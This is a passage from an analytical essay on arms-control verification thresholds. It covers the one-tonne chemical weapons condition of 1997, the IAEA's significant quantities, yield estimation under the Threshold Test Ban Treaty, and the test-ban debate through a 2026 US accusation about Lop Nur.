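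On 17 April 1997 Jesse Helms, by then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, submitted 33 conditions for American ratification, printed in the Congressional Record as *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997). Condition 33 would have kept the United States out until the President certified that compliance was "effectively verifiable". The Director of Central Intelligence would first have had to certify high confidence that American intelligence could detect both militarily significant violations "in a timely fashion" and patterns of marginal violations over time. The condition defined a militarily significant amount as one metric ton or more of agent, and timely detection as detection within a year of the violation.

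Apart from the two numbers, nearly all of this came from Nitze and Baker. But Nitze had asked for detection in time to respond, and condition 33 did not mention a response.

### Where the tonne came from

The drafters did not explain how they arrived at a tonne, and General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had declined to give a figure. He had testified that the quantity depended on the military objective, the weather, the terrain, the number of troops, the agent and the weapon, and how well the other side could protect itself, and that "it would be difficult to cite a specific amount as militarily significant". A senator who supported the treaty quoted him in a speech printed in the Congressional Record for 23 April.

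The one-tonne figure had appeared in two other places. The convention lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes, such as testing protective equipment. If the drafters took their number from there, it was an awkward choice, because condition 33 would have treated one more hidden tonne as a military threat. Military witnesses had also said that a tonne could matter in the hands of terrorists. Shalikashvili thought it might have a real political impact, especially against people without protection. That danger is serious, but it is different from a chemical attack on an army in the field.

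Estimates for actual wars were much higher. Mengel, Dee and colleagues (1994), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Verifiability Assessment*, a study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that 100 tonnes was "generally considered" militarily significant in a regional conflict. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) allowed that even less might do for a country that only wanted to fight its neighbours. (The sources mix metric and American tons, which differ by about a tenth.)

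| Amount of agent | What it was, or was thought enough for | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ton | A terrorist attack with political effects | Shalikashvili |
| 100 tons or less | A war between neighbours | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |
| Tens of tons a month | What Iran and Iraq used against each other without altering the course of their war | Senate speech of 23 April |
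| Several hundred to 1,000 tons | Seriously disrupting American logistics in a war | Defense Department studies, cited in the same speech |
| About 30,000 tons | The American stockpile | Same speech |
| 40,000 tons | The stockpile Russia had declared | Senate Select Committee on Intelligence |

Even the figure of 100 tonnes is hard to reconcile with the Iran-Iraq War. An army using 30 tons a month would use up 100 tons in little more than three months, and several years of such use did not decide that war. Larsen (2001), in *Chemical Warfare, Terrorism, and National Defense*, a US Army War College paper, concludes that gas has never been a "war winner" and works best against an unprepared enemy who cannot reply in kind. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas and nerve agents on the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed an estimated 5,000 people, according to The New Atlantis (2010).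 The same bombs would have done far less harm to soldiers wearing masks and suits. A threshold for chemical weapons therefore depends partly on how well the defender is protected, and it should rise when the defender buys better masks.

The one-year deadline was also poorly connected to the danger. It was rather lax, although the condition was very strict about quantity. Suppose a state secretly makes 10 tonnes a month, passing one tonne within a few days. American analysts could find the plant a year after that and still meet the deadline, but by then the state would have about 120 tonnes, enough for a regional war by Mengel's figure.

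### What the intelligence agencies could detect

A tonne of liquid agent takes up about a cubic metre. Even the treaty's supporters conceded that American intelligence would never reliably find an amount that small.

The intelligence agencies had also acknowledged limits in detecting larger amounts. They had poor confidence in their ability to monitor the hardest parts of the convention, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's summary of their National Intelligence Estimate. The convention covers a great many chemical plants around the world, most of which have legitimate business, and most forbidden activity is easy to hide or disguise. James Woolsey, Director of Central Intelligence until 1995, had said that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations. A speaker at a hearing on 17 April 1997, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical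 Weapons Convention*, quoted him and added that George Tenet, the acting director, had confirmed his view.

In June 1994 John Holum, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that the whole executive branch considered the Chemical Weapons Convention effectively verifiable. Three months earlier, his agency's report had said that monitoring was insufficient to detect all prohibited activity with high confidence. The two statements are compatible only if the violations that matter are large. The report said that a programme on the scale of the Soviet Union's would be difficult to conceal completely. This did little to reassure the senators on the committee, because the Soviet stock had been at least 40,000 tonnes and most of the plausible schemes for cheating involved between 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

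Whether the Chemical Weapons Convention could be adequately verified depended on the threshold for a militarily significant violation. Verification plainly fell short at a threshold of one tonne but was probably adequate at 40,000 tonnes. Defence planners cared most about the range from about 100 to 1,000 tonnes, for which public evidence was limited.

Supporters argued that analysts would not have to find the agent itself. To use a tonne of nerve agent, an army also needs shells or bombs to put it in, depots that can handle it safely, and troops who have practised using it. Richard Perle, a critic of the convention, agreed that possessing lethal chemicals did not amount to a military capability. Mengel and colleagues similarly argued that each step, from producing the agent to filling and storing munitions, offers another chance of detection.

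This is the same argument Nitze made about the SS-20s, and it has the same weakness. It works best against a state that starts from nothing. The senators thought the easiest significant violation would be to leave part of an existing stock undeclared, which requires little more than a storage area. An army that already had chemical weapons would also have shells and trained people, so it would have taken the long series of suspicious steps before the convention took effect.

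Iraq was the only recent case of inspectors searching a country that was determined to hide such things. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors could go almost anywhere in Iraq, take samples and read documents. Karen Jansen, an American army officer who had led some of the teams, was encouraged that they had uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme and found machinery for making chemical bomb casings in a sugar factory in Mosul. She thought a trained inspector could tell when something was wrong at a site, even without a "smoking gun". But the National Intelligence Estimate stressed that, after years of these inspections, nobody could give an accurate account of the chemical weapons Iraq had made.

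Jansen and the Estimate were both right, because they dealt with different questions. Jansen's evidence shows that inspectors can establish that a state is cheating. The Estimate concerned how much the state had hidden, which must be known to apply a threshold set in tonnes. Inspectors under the convention would also have less access than the teams in Iraq had.

### The case for a treaty that fails the test

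Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator on the committee, put the opponents' case in his additional views to the 1994 report. He wrote that the agencies could verify compliance by those who wanted to comply, but would have great difficulty with those who posed the greatest threat. He objected that thousands of law-abiding American companies would have to bear the burden of declarations and inspections. He also expected the treaty to make people complacent, so that spending on chemical defences would fall.

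Another senator, Rod Grams, said in the Congressional Record that he had supported START II because the United States could detect significant violations of it with high confidence, and that he wanted the same for the chemical weapons treaty. The comparison was less fair than it sounded, because Perry had set the START II threshold at "many hundreds" of extra warheads, while condition 33 set the chemical threshold at a cubic metre of liquid.

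Claiborne Pell had already rejected the demand for high confidence during an earlier attempt at ratification. He said in the Congressional Record (1996) that silos, submarines and bombers can be counted, but that chemical weapons were a new field with fewer certainties. He kept the requirement that the United States detect any militarily significant activity and respond before its security suffered, but he was rather vague about how it could be sure of doing so without high confidence in detection.

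The stronger reply was to drop Nitze's test and compare the world with the treaty to the world without it. American intelligence had to look for foreign chemical weapons in either case. The convention would prohibit stockpiles, give analysts declarations to check against their own information, and provide a right to ask for inspections. Woolsey would not promise high confidence, but he called the convention a new tool for his agencies. In a newspaper article with Ronald Lehman, a former arms control director, and David Kay, who had led inspections in Iraq, he argued that inspection could slow a secret programme, make it more expensive and less effective, and produce evidence to persuade doubtful allies.

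The cheat's calculation from the INF case illustrates how defences and the threat of retaliation reduce the verification a treaty needs. A cheat loses on average if pr, the chance of being both caught and punished, exceeds 1 − K/G, where K is the cost of hiding the weapons and G is what they are worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical arsenal is worth 100 to its owner and costs 20 to hide. Then pr has to exceed 0.8, a level no one would have promised. If American troops have good masks and can retaliate with overwhelming conventional force, the arsenal may be worth only 40, and pr has to exceed 0.5. If inspections also raise the cost of hiding it to 30, pr only has to exceed 0.25.

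The American position relied heavily on conventional force. The United States had at first wanted to keep 500 tons of chemical agent for at least eight years, in case other countries stayed out of the convention. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, many governments objected, and after the Gulf War the Bush administration decided to do without chemical retaliation. Iraq had not used its chemical munitions in the war, which officials attributed to unspecific threats of harsher action. By 1997 the United States was committed to destroying its stockpile whether or not it joined the convention, so it gave up little by joining.

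Relying on masks and conventional forces has two problems. They lower the value of an enemy's chemical weapons with or without a treaty, so they make cheating matter less but also reduce the treaty's benefit. The protection was also incomplete. In Condition 11, the Senate said that American forces were "inadequately equipped, organized, trained and exercised" for chemical and biological defence. It told the Secretary of Defense to correct this, which at least addressed Wallop's fear of complacency. The condition may have been the most useful of all for verification, because better protection raises the amount of agent an enemy would have to hide.

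On 23 April the Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) claimed that the tide had turned against ratification. The next day, five days before the convention took effect, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 (Voteview, *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51*). The senators had removed five conditions, including condition 33, and kept the other 28.

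The Senate's conditions replaced a numerical threshold with a procedure for judging violations and responding to them. Condition 10 cites the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their monitoring and asks for at least four briefings a year on compliance. It also requires an annual report that judges the military significance of each compliance problem, case by case. Condition 13 addresses Iklé's question of what follows detection. If the President finds a serious violation, he must seek a challenge inspection, press the violator at the highest diplomatic level, apply any sanctions the law requires and, once noncompliance is established, go to the UN Security Council. If the violation lasts more than a year, he must ask the Senate whether the United States should stay in the treaty.

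### A few kilograms in Tokyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. They killed 13 people, and thousands more sought medical treatment. The cult used a few kilograms of impure agent. If it used about 5 kilograms, the tonne in condition 33 was 200 times that amount.

No general would call 5 kilograms militarily significant, but Larsen describes the attack as a "wake up call" for the United States. The New Atlantis notes that some analysts hesitate to call chemical arms weapons of mass destruction, because it would take a large quantity of sarin to cause thousands of casualties in the open air. It responds that assessing a threat should include how likely an attack is as well as how much harm it could do.

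The tonne measures neither danger well. It is too small for a battlefield and far too large for a subway. Lowering the threshold to a few kilograms would not have helped, since no inspectorate could find such amounts across the whole chemical industry. The senators accepted as much in condition 19, which says that the convention would not have prevented the Tokyo attack. Its main contribution against terrorists lies elsewhere, in the duty of each member to make these activities a crime on its territory and to control trade in the ingredients. (Japan had signed the convention by the time of the attack but did not ratify it until that September.)

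### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used fixed numbers for decades. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check that none of it has gone missing. The standard agreement for these inspections, drafted in the early 1970s, gives their purpose as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". This is close to Nitze's later wording, and just as vague. The agency and its advisers then set numbers for "timely" and "significant quantities".

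A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of a state making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It includes an allowance for material lost in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of that isotope. For uranium below 20 per cent, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the state would have to enrich it further.

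The time limits are based on how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency calls this the conversion time, and assumes the state has everything else ready.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | Days to a few weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
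| Low-enriched and natural uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

The 2022 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* leaves these values unchanged. The agency may allow itself more time in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

Unlike the year in condition 33, these limits vary with the danger, and the agency aims to detect a loss sooner when a state could use the material more quickly. Even so, the goals do not satisfy the timing condition. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection might have its weapon parts in ten days, and the agency could meet its goal if it discovered the loss nearly three weeks after that. For used fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goal is about equal to the longest conversion time, which leaves no time to respond. Early detection may still deter a state that fears exposure, but a government that wants to stop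 the weapon needs more warning than the goals provide.

Measurement is another difficulty. Inspectors can count sealed containers in a store, but at a plant that dissolves used fuel and separates plutonium from it, they have to measure liquids and powders, and no measurement is exact. At a large plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 per cent in the yearly balance would be 80 kilograms. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be about 3.3 times the standard error, which is 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. More frequent balances, cameras and seals make smaller losses much easier to detect, but accounting alone cannot reliably detect a loss of 8 kilograms at such a plant.

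### Are the quantities too large?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that the agency's amounts were badly out of date and should be cut to about an eighth of their size. The Nagasaki bomb of 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, so the agency's threshold of 8 kilograms is reasonable for a state that copies that design and wastes some metal. The US Department of Energy has since stated that 4 kilograms is hypothetically enough for one weapon. By that figure, a state could take 7 kilograms, enough for a bomb, and stay below the threshold.

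The critics seem to be right about the physics, but it is less clear whether the agency should change the significant quantity. Halving it would not make any instrument more accurate. At the large plant above, the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect would still be 263 kilograms, but it would count as 66 significant quantities instead of 33. At small sites, however, a lower threshold would direct more attention to stocks that now receive less, and inspectors could probably use it to improve verification there.

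The time limits have also become outdated. A state with many modern centrifuges can turn low-enriched uranium into weapon-grade uranium within weeks, while the general goal for low-enriched uranium is still a year, although in practice inspectors visit enrichment plants much more often. A limit on the computing used to train AI models would become outdated in the same way if developers learned to train equally capable models with less.

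Iraq exposed a larger gap than either of these. It belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of its declared material while it built its enrichment programme elsewhere. Inspectors could have accounted for every declared gram and still missed the programme. Changing the 8-kilogram threshold would not have helped, so in 1997 the agency's members approved a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

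### Fixed and judged thresholds

A numerical threshold suits plutonium better than nerve agent, mainly because of physics. A nuclear explosion requires a minimum amount of material, and a country without nuclear weapons that acquires that much can build its first one, which immediately changes its strategic position. Going from 99 to 101 tonnes of sarin makes no comparable difference. The threshold also matters less for a country that already has thousands of warheads. Another 8 kilograms of plutonium would change little about what Russia can do, and the agency's standard inspections were not designed for such states.

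A fixed number also lets inspectors avoid a political argument at each visit. They can apply the same 8-kilogram threshold to friendly and hostile countries, and outsiders can check whether the inspectors have met their goal. The Joint Chiefs gave no number for START, so no one could show that American intelligence had fallen short.

But whoever chooses the number may choose it to get the result they want. With START, the risk was that the threshold would be set high to save the treaty. Condition 33, whatever its drafters intended, instead set a threshold so low that no President could have given the certificate, and the senator who spoke on 23 April called it "strictly a killer condition". Mengel and colleagues complained that the convention's own reporting limits were well above a militarily significant amount, because lower limits would have burdened too many ordinary factories.

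The IAEA's threshold triggers less than condition 33 would have, which is partly why it has lasted. If 8 kilograms appear to be missing, inspectors go back, measure again and ask the state to explain. A mistake at that stage wastes some time and causes some embarrassment. The agency's board of governors decides separately whether a state has broken its obligations and whether to report it to the Security Council, and it has no set threshold in kilograms for those decisions.

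## The nuclear test bans: explosions too small to detect

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, forbade underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. That is the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency's 8 kilograms, this limit is itself the treaty obligation. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the air, in space and under water, and a companion treaty of 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to nuclear explosions for civil engineering.

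The choice of 150 kilotons had little to do with verification. Fred Iklé, by then director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing below 150. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993) give this account in *The Politics of Verification* and note that seismologists could readily have monitored any of the three limits. The treaty took effect only in 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger weapons first. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that the United States had used the time to get the data it needed for its next warheads, and that it assumed the Soviets had done the same.

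### Reading a yield from a tremor

An underground explosion sends compression waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the largest wave in the first few seconds of the recording, correct for distance, and take a logarithm to get the magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

**magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + site correction**

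The values the United States used are classified. A well-known published formula for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log(yield in kilotons), which gives a magnitude of 6.08 for 150 kilotons. Because of the logarithm, an error of only 0.1 in magnitude becomes an error of about 36 per cent in yield.

The site correction caused most of the trouble. The original formula came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the Kazakh site is cold and solid and transmits that energy well, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. American scientists had known about such differences since at least 1965, when they exploded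 an 80-kiloton bomb on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

### What a factor of two means

In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials described their estimates of the yield of Soviet tests as accurate to within a factor of two. This means that if the Soviets exploded exactly 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half between 118 and 190.

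The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports the sceptics' view that this made the treaty "basically unverifiable". A Pentagon witness told the Senate in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test has only a one in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less. They are right, but a cheat does not need a measurement that low. A legal test of 150 kilotons would be measured above 300 about once in 40 times, so a cautious government might accuse the other side only when the estimate was above 300. If errors are purely random, the chances under this rule are as follows.

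| True yield (kilotons) | One test reads 150 or less | One test reads above 300 | At least one of ten reads above 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 200 | 21% | 13% | 74% |
| 300 | 2.5% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 450 | 0.1% | 87% | Almost 100% |

A single test at twice the limit could therefore escape an accusation half the time, which is much worse than one chance in 40, but a series of such tests would be much less likely to escape. The rule can also produce false accusations. As the first row shows, ten legal tests have a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one reading above 300.

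Random errors do not help a cheating state much, because it cannot know in advance which way they will fall. An error in the site correction could help it more, because it shifts every estimate in the same direction. If American analysts had corrected too much for Soviet geology, every Soviet test would have looked smaller than it was, and Moscow might have guessed this. The two sides can remove most of this systematic error through calibration, by measuring a few explosions of known yield at the site.

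### "Likely" violations

The Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a site correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet yields. If the right correction is 0.4 of a magnitude unit and b is 0.75, a legal test of 150 kilotons would be estimated at 512 kilotons with no correction and still at 277 kilotons with half the correction.

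In February 1985 Ronald Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit (Reagan Library (1985)), and his administration repeated the charge in 1987. Seismologists objected, and Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charge on a failure to allow properly for the geology of the two test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had central estimates above 150 kilotons, all within the scatter expected from legal tests. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to break the limit.

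Van der Vink had directed that study, so his later article with Paine does not independently confirm it. But the comparison with American tests is strong evidence, because the US government knew the yields of its own bombs.

The administration also argued that violations of this size would matter. The Pentagon witness said that most Soviet land-based missiles now carried warheads in the 500-kiloton range, so tests at 300 to 450 kilotons could no longer be dismissed as militarily unimportant. The White House's *NSDD 202*, a presidential directive, more cautiously discussed what the Soviets would gain "if" their yields had been substantially above 150 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations, by contrast, had thought that the United States would detect sustained testing above the limit and that a single undetected test would bring little advantage. Their reasoning was sound on the numbers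 in the table. It's hard to see why a country would risk a treaty for one or two tests when it had probably already collected the data it wanted.

### A cable in a second hole

Reagan asked the Soviets to accept an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Analysts use the rate at which the cable shortens to determine how fast the shock wave is expanding, and calculate the yield from that speed. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion would usually fall between 115 and 195 kilotons.

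The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismology could do about as well if the two sides calibrated the test sites and put seismometers inside the Soviet Union. It also noticed that the administration now wanted a factor of 1.3, although a factor of two had counted as adequate in 1974. Many people suspected that the administration had chosen 1.3 because CORRTEX could achieve it.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured one of the other's explosions. At the Nevada test, according to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave a yield between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. The American negotiator said the yield was clearly below the limit. He was probably right, since even a reading of 163 exceeds the limit by well under CORRTEX's claimed error. The United States had used rather similar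 evidence to accuse the Soviet Union of testing above the limit.

CORRTEX also needs advance notice of a test, so it cannot help monitor a treaty that bans all tests. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government considered this an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX could not be spent on a complete ban.

George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification rules in June 1990. The rules allowed on-site inspection of every test above 35 kilotons, and CORRTEX and local seismometers for every test above 50. To disguise a 300-kiloton explosion, a cheating state would now have to make it look like 35 kilotons instead of 150. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990), that might require an enormous secret cavity that would cost hundreds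 of millions of dollars and take years to dig.

The committee had asked General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to tell the intelligence agencies what level of evasion he would consider militarily significant. The same committee wanted this procedure for START two years later. The public findings give no number, but they apply the idea of military significance. The Soviets could test slightly above 150 kilotons without the United States being certain of it, but American experts could think of no reason they would want to. The senators concluded that the Soviets had committed no major violations in the past but might have committed "a few slight" ones. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990.

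### Why a small explosion can escape

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, however small. Its members have to find out whether a nuclear explosion happened at all, instead of arguing, as before, over whether one was 140 kilotons or 160.

A seismometer always records some background motion from wind, waves and traffic, which can hide a weak signal. But detecting a signal is usually easier than identifying its cause. In 1985 an array of instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Earthquakes are about ten times as common for each step down in magnitude, and mines and quarries set off chemical explosions that look much like small nuclear ones. So as the yield falls, monitors have to distinguish a possible nuclear test from a rapidly growing number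 of earthquakes and chemical explosions.

The tester may also try to hide the explosion. The method that worries experts most is decoupling, setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The pressure spreads over the cavity walls, so much less of the energy passes into the rock as seismic waves. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling weakens low-frequency waves by a factor of up to 70 and high-frequency waves by a factor of 7 to 10. By the formula for Kazakhstan, a one-kiloton test in hard rock has a magnitude of 4.45, and dividing the signal by 70 lowers that to about 2.6, the size of a minor earthquake. The Office did not think decoupling was credible above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly dig a cavity large and strong enough.

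Adding seismometers lowers the size of the smallest explosion that can be detected, but never to zero. The Office of Technology Assessment said in 1988 that a complete ban could still count as adequately verifiable if its advantages outweighed the significance of any tests too small to detect. The Senate debated this question in 1999.

### The Senate says no

Bill Clinton signed the treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate the following year, where Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held it back. In the autumn of 1999 the Republican leaders, who knew they could defeat it, agreed to a short debate. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes in favour and 51 against, 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

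William Cohen, Clinton's defence secretary, had told senators that the United States would not detect every concealed test but would detect any level of testing that could undermine the American deterrent. His argument applied Harold Brown's double bind of 1979 to explosions instead of missiles. Shortly before the vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure Russia was complying. The report did not contradict Cohen, but it made his position harder to defend in public.

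Besides questioning verification, many opponents doubted that the United States could keep its warheads safe and reliable without testing them again. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, opposed the test ban partly for this reason. The two doubts reinforce each other, because if testing helps maintain warheads, a country that tests secretly gains a benefit that a country honouring the ban gives up.

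### What could a tester learn?

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, tried to answer this question in *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Their committee judged that if nobody tried to hide a test, monitors could detect and identify it with high confidence at 1 kiloton or more anywhere, and at about 0.1 kilotons or more in hard rock across much of the Northern Hemisphere. A state that tried to hide a test could not be confident of success above 1 or 2 kilotons.

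The committee then found that what a state could achieve below that limit depended on its experience of testing. A state with little experience could already build a crude fission weapon without any test, and testing might help it make one somewhat lighter or more efficient. An experienced state could confirm that compact weapons with yields up to 1 or 2 kilotons worked, and could partly develop a new primary, the fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. The committee concluded that secret testing within these limits would threaten American security much less than a world in which everybody tested freely.

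A second committee reported in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), after ten years of improvements in monitoring. It judged that, even with full decoupling, a state testing in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep its chance of detection at or below 10 per cent. If each test carries an independent 10 per cent risk, ten tests have a 65 per cent chance of exposing the programme. The committee thought that Russia and China would need several tests of multiple kilotons before they could rely on a strategic weapon outside their past experience, and that the United States would probably detect such tests. Russia, which had long practice with extremely small tests, might get some benefit from them in maintaining or modernising its arsenal, but it was unclear what use China could make of them.

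### Two views of an undetectable test

Supporters of the treaty infer from these findings that undetectable tests cannot change the nuclear balance. Their argument fits Paul Nitze's criterion, which is that militarily significant violations be detected in time to respond. The tests that would give Russia or China a new kind of strategic weapon are large enough to detect, and building and deploying the weapon would take years more, so the United States would have time to respond. It can also respond faster if it keeps its test site and laboratories ready, an idea that goes back to conditions the Senate attached to the 1963 treaty.

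The inference is good for strategic weapons but weaker for small battlefield weapons, because a weapon with a yield of a few hundred tonnes may not need a larger test. Whether such weapons could alter the balance depends on how one expects a war to be fought. They would add little to Russia's ability to destroy American cities, but they might affect whether its generals thought a limited nuclear strike was practical.

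The other side argues that the treaty could restrain the United States more than other states. In 2009, members of a congressional commission on strategic posture who opposed the treaty complained that it does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States reads it as banning any explosive test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Another state might read it more loosely, or ignore it, and run small tests for decades while American designers abstained. The gain from each test may be small, but the gains would add up, much as critics of SALT II said of small violations. James Baker's requirement for START, that monitors should also detect patterns of marginal violations, would be very hard to meet if every test were too small to detect.

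This is a serious objection, but it holds only if the tests are worth more to Russia or China than to the United States. The 2012 committee thought extremely small tests would add little to the tools American laboratories already have for maintaining warheads. If so, the United States gives up little by abstaining, though Russia might still gain something from testing.

Opponents also say that a ban on all nuclear tests is defective if nobody can verify it down to zero yield. A treaty that allowed tests up to a limit such as 500 tonnes would match the law more closely to what monitors can identify. But it would legalize the sub-kiloton tests that worry the opponents. It would also revive the old dispute about yields, because a test measured at 600 tonnes might have been a legal one of 450. Under a complete ban, any explosion that monitors can identify as nuclear is a violation whatever its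 size, which makes the ban easier to apply than a limit. A complete ban is harder to apply to tests too small to identify, because a government may be convinced of a violation that it cannot prove.

### Two small events near Lop Nur

Something like this happened in 2026. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 specific states must ratify it first. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. But the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs 307 of the planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories.

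American officials had said since 2019 that Russia was probably conducting tests that produced some nuclear yield, and in 2020 the State Department raised concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's test site. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing. A few days later he said in a television interview that Russia and China were testing secretly. Responding to the October announcement, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that his network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). That claim was too strong, as in February 2026 he put the network's detection limit at about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima yield.

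On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, had used decoupling to hide its testing, and had prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (*Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*). Floyd answered the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave a time and a magnitude of 2.75 for the event (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). He said the signal, recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, fitted neither mining nor an earthquake, and he called it "a singular explosion" (Arise News, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*).

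Floyd then confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said that both were far below the level at which the system can identify a nuclear test, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone (Floyd 2026). His coordinates put the events about 60 kilometres apart, though locations based on such weak signals are rough.

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to roughly 5 tonnes of explosive in hard rock by the formula for Kazakhstan, which seismologists did not design for events this small. If a cavity had reduced the signal by a factor of 10, the yield would have been about 120 tonnes, and if by a factor of 70, about 1.6 kilotons. The magnitude is therefore compatible with the test that DiNanno described, but also with a modest chemical blast or an earthquake, so Yeaw's case depends on the shape of the signal.

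China denied the charge and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume testing. Its ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd's first statement as a refutation (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026)), but a network that identifies tests above 500 tonnes cannot rule out smaller ones. The United States may have better evidence than the seismic record. DiNanno's claim about "designated" yields must come from another source, since no seismometer can measure the yield a tester planned. But the officials did not publish that evidence, and the charge is possible but unproven on the evidence they did publish. If the treaty were in force, its members could have asked China for an explanation and requested an on-site inspection, although an inspection years after the event might not find much.

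If the accusation is correct, one test of a few hundred tonnes might have helped China check a primary or a small battlefield weapon. By the 2012 committee's judgement, it would not have given China a new strategic weapon, so it would probably not count as militarily significant. A long series would be more worrying, so the American charge that China had prepared for further tests matters more than the single event.

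Trump's "equal basis" leaves the American response unclear. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, said in November 2025 that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and when DiNanno made his accusation, the United States had not set one off since September 1992. If Washington matched the tests it attributes to China, it would not undo anything China had learned, and it would give China a reason to test openly and at higher yields. China has carried out about 45 declared tests and the United States more than a thousand, so Chinese designers probably have more to learn from a return to testing than American ones do.

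## New START: cheating that officials said would not pay

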